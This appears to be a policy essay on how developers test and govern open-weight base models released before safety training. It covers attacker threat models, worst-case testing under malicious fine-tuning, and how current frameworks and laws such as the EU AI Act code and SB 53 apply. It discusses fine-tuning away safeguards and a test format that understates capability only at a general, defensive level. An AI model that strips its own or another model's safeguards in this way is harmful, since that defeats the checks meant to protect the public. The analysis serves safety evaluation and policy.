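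The test format can hide how capable a base model is. Many base models produce gibberish in a chat format but do well in plain text. Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for those at the same level, and lighter checks for those well below. A developer who tested a base model in the wrong format could easily place it in the lightest category.

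Zhang argues that test results are hard to interpret unless the developer first says which attacker it has in mind. He proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and available time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. OpenAI assumed an attacker who scores high on nearly all of these, while Wang and colleagues assumed one with no special skill who can copy a prompt. A base model needs tests with both. Tests with the well-funded attacker show how much harm the weights make possible, and tests with the unskilled one give a better idea of how many people could cause it.

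Even a thorough test can't prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still restrict access to Opus if new evidence appears, but a developer can't restrict access to a base model it has already published, which is a reason to leave a wider margin for error.

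*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), published almost a year after OpenAI's tests, describes evaluation under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

### What the guidance covers

The main guidance on open-weight models supports worst-case testing but gives no separate rules for base models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that developers should assess the risks before releasing open-weight models, including the risk that somebody will fine-tune away the safeguards. Their chapter on these models distinguishes seven levels of access, from fully closed models to releases that include the weights, data and code without restrictions. The levels depend on what the developer shares and on what terms, not on the stage of training, so a base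 model and its chat version would fall on the same level if the developer published both in the same way.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda whose priorities for open-weight models include worst-case testing before release, filtering of training data, better unlearning and tools for tracing harmful models. Filtering applies most directly to base models because it takes effect before any safety training. Its discussion of open-weight models doesn't mention releasing a model before safety training.

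Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed guidance. They sort releases into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and setting stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Both principles work for base models because neither assumes that the model refuses anything.

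Other parts of the framework fit base models less well. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies once the weights are public, so the remaining risk depends largely on how well it survives further training. A base model has no safety training, so its risk depends on what it knows and can do. Tse and colleagues also describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences, and a developer of a base model would have to rely mainly on that.

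The term "base model" could also confuse readers. A release belongs in the green zone if the risk is acceptable for both "the base model" and later modifications, such as versions without refusals. Here "base model" seems to mean the model as released, which would usually be a chat model, rather than one that has only been pretrained.

The closest thing to a rule for base models comes from Tse and colleagues, who advise developers to retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its training data, post-training or release method. A base model has had no post-training, so a developer who followed this advice could hardly rely on refusal tests from the chat version.

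The EU's AI Act applies to both open and closed models. Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release because developers can do little to monitor an open-weight model afterwards. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of open-licence models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties don't depend on whether a model has had safety training, so they appear to apply to any base model that poses systemic risk.

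Responsibility is less clear when somebody else makes a base model into an assistant. Under the code, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant might meet that test. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a company that builds an assistant with a prompt alone probably hasn't modified the model in this sense, even though the prompt determines whether the assistant refuses anything.

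California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. Zhang observes that governments have mostly required this kind of transparency and seldom prescribed technical measures. Such a law may reveal how a developer decides whether to publish a base model, but it doesn't prescribe how to test one. Government bodies in the US and the UK have recognized that restricting the release of frontier weights is among the strongest safeguards, but according to Zhang, there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so.
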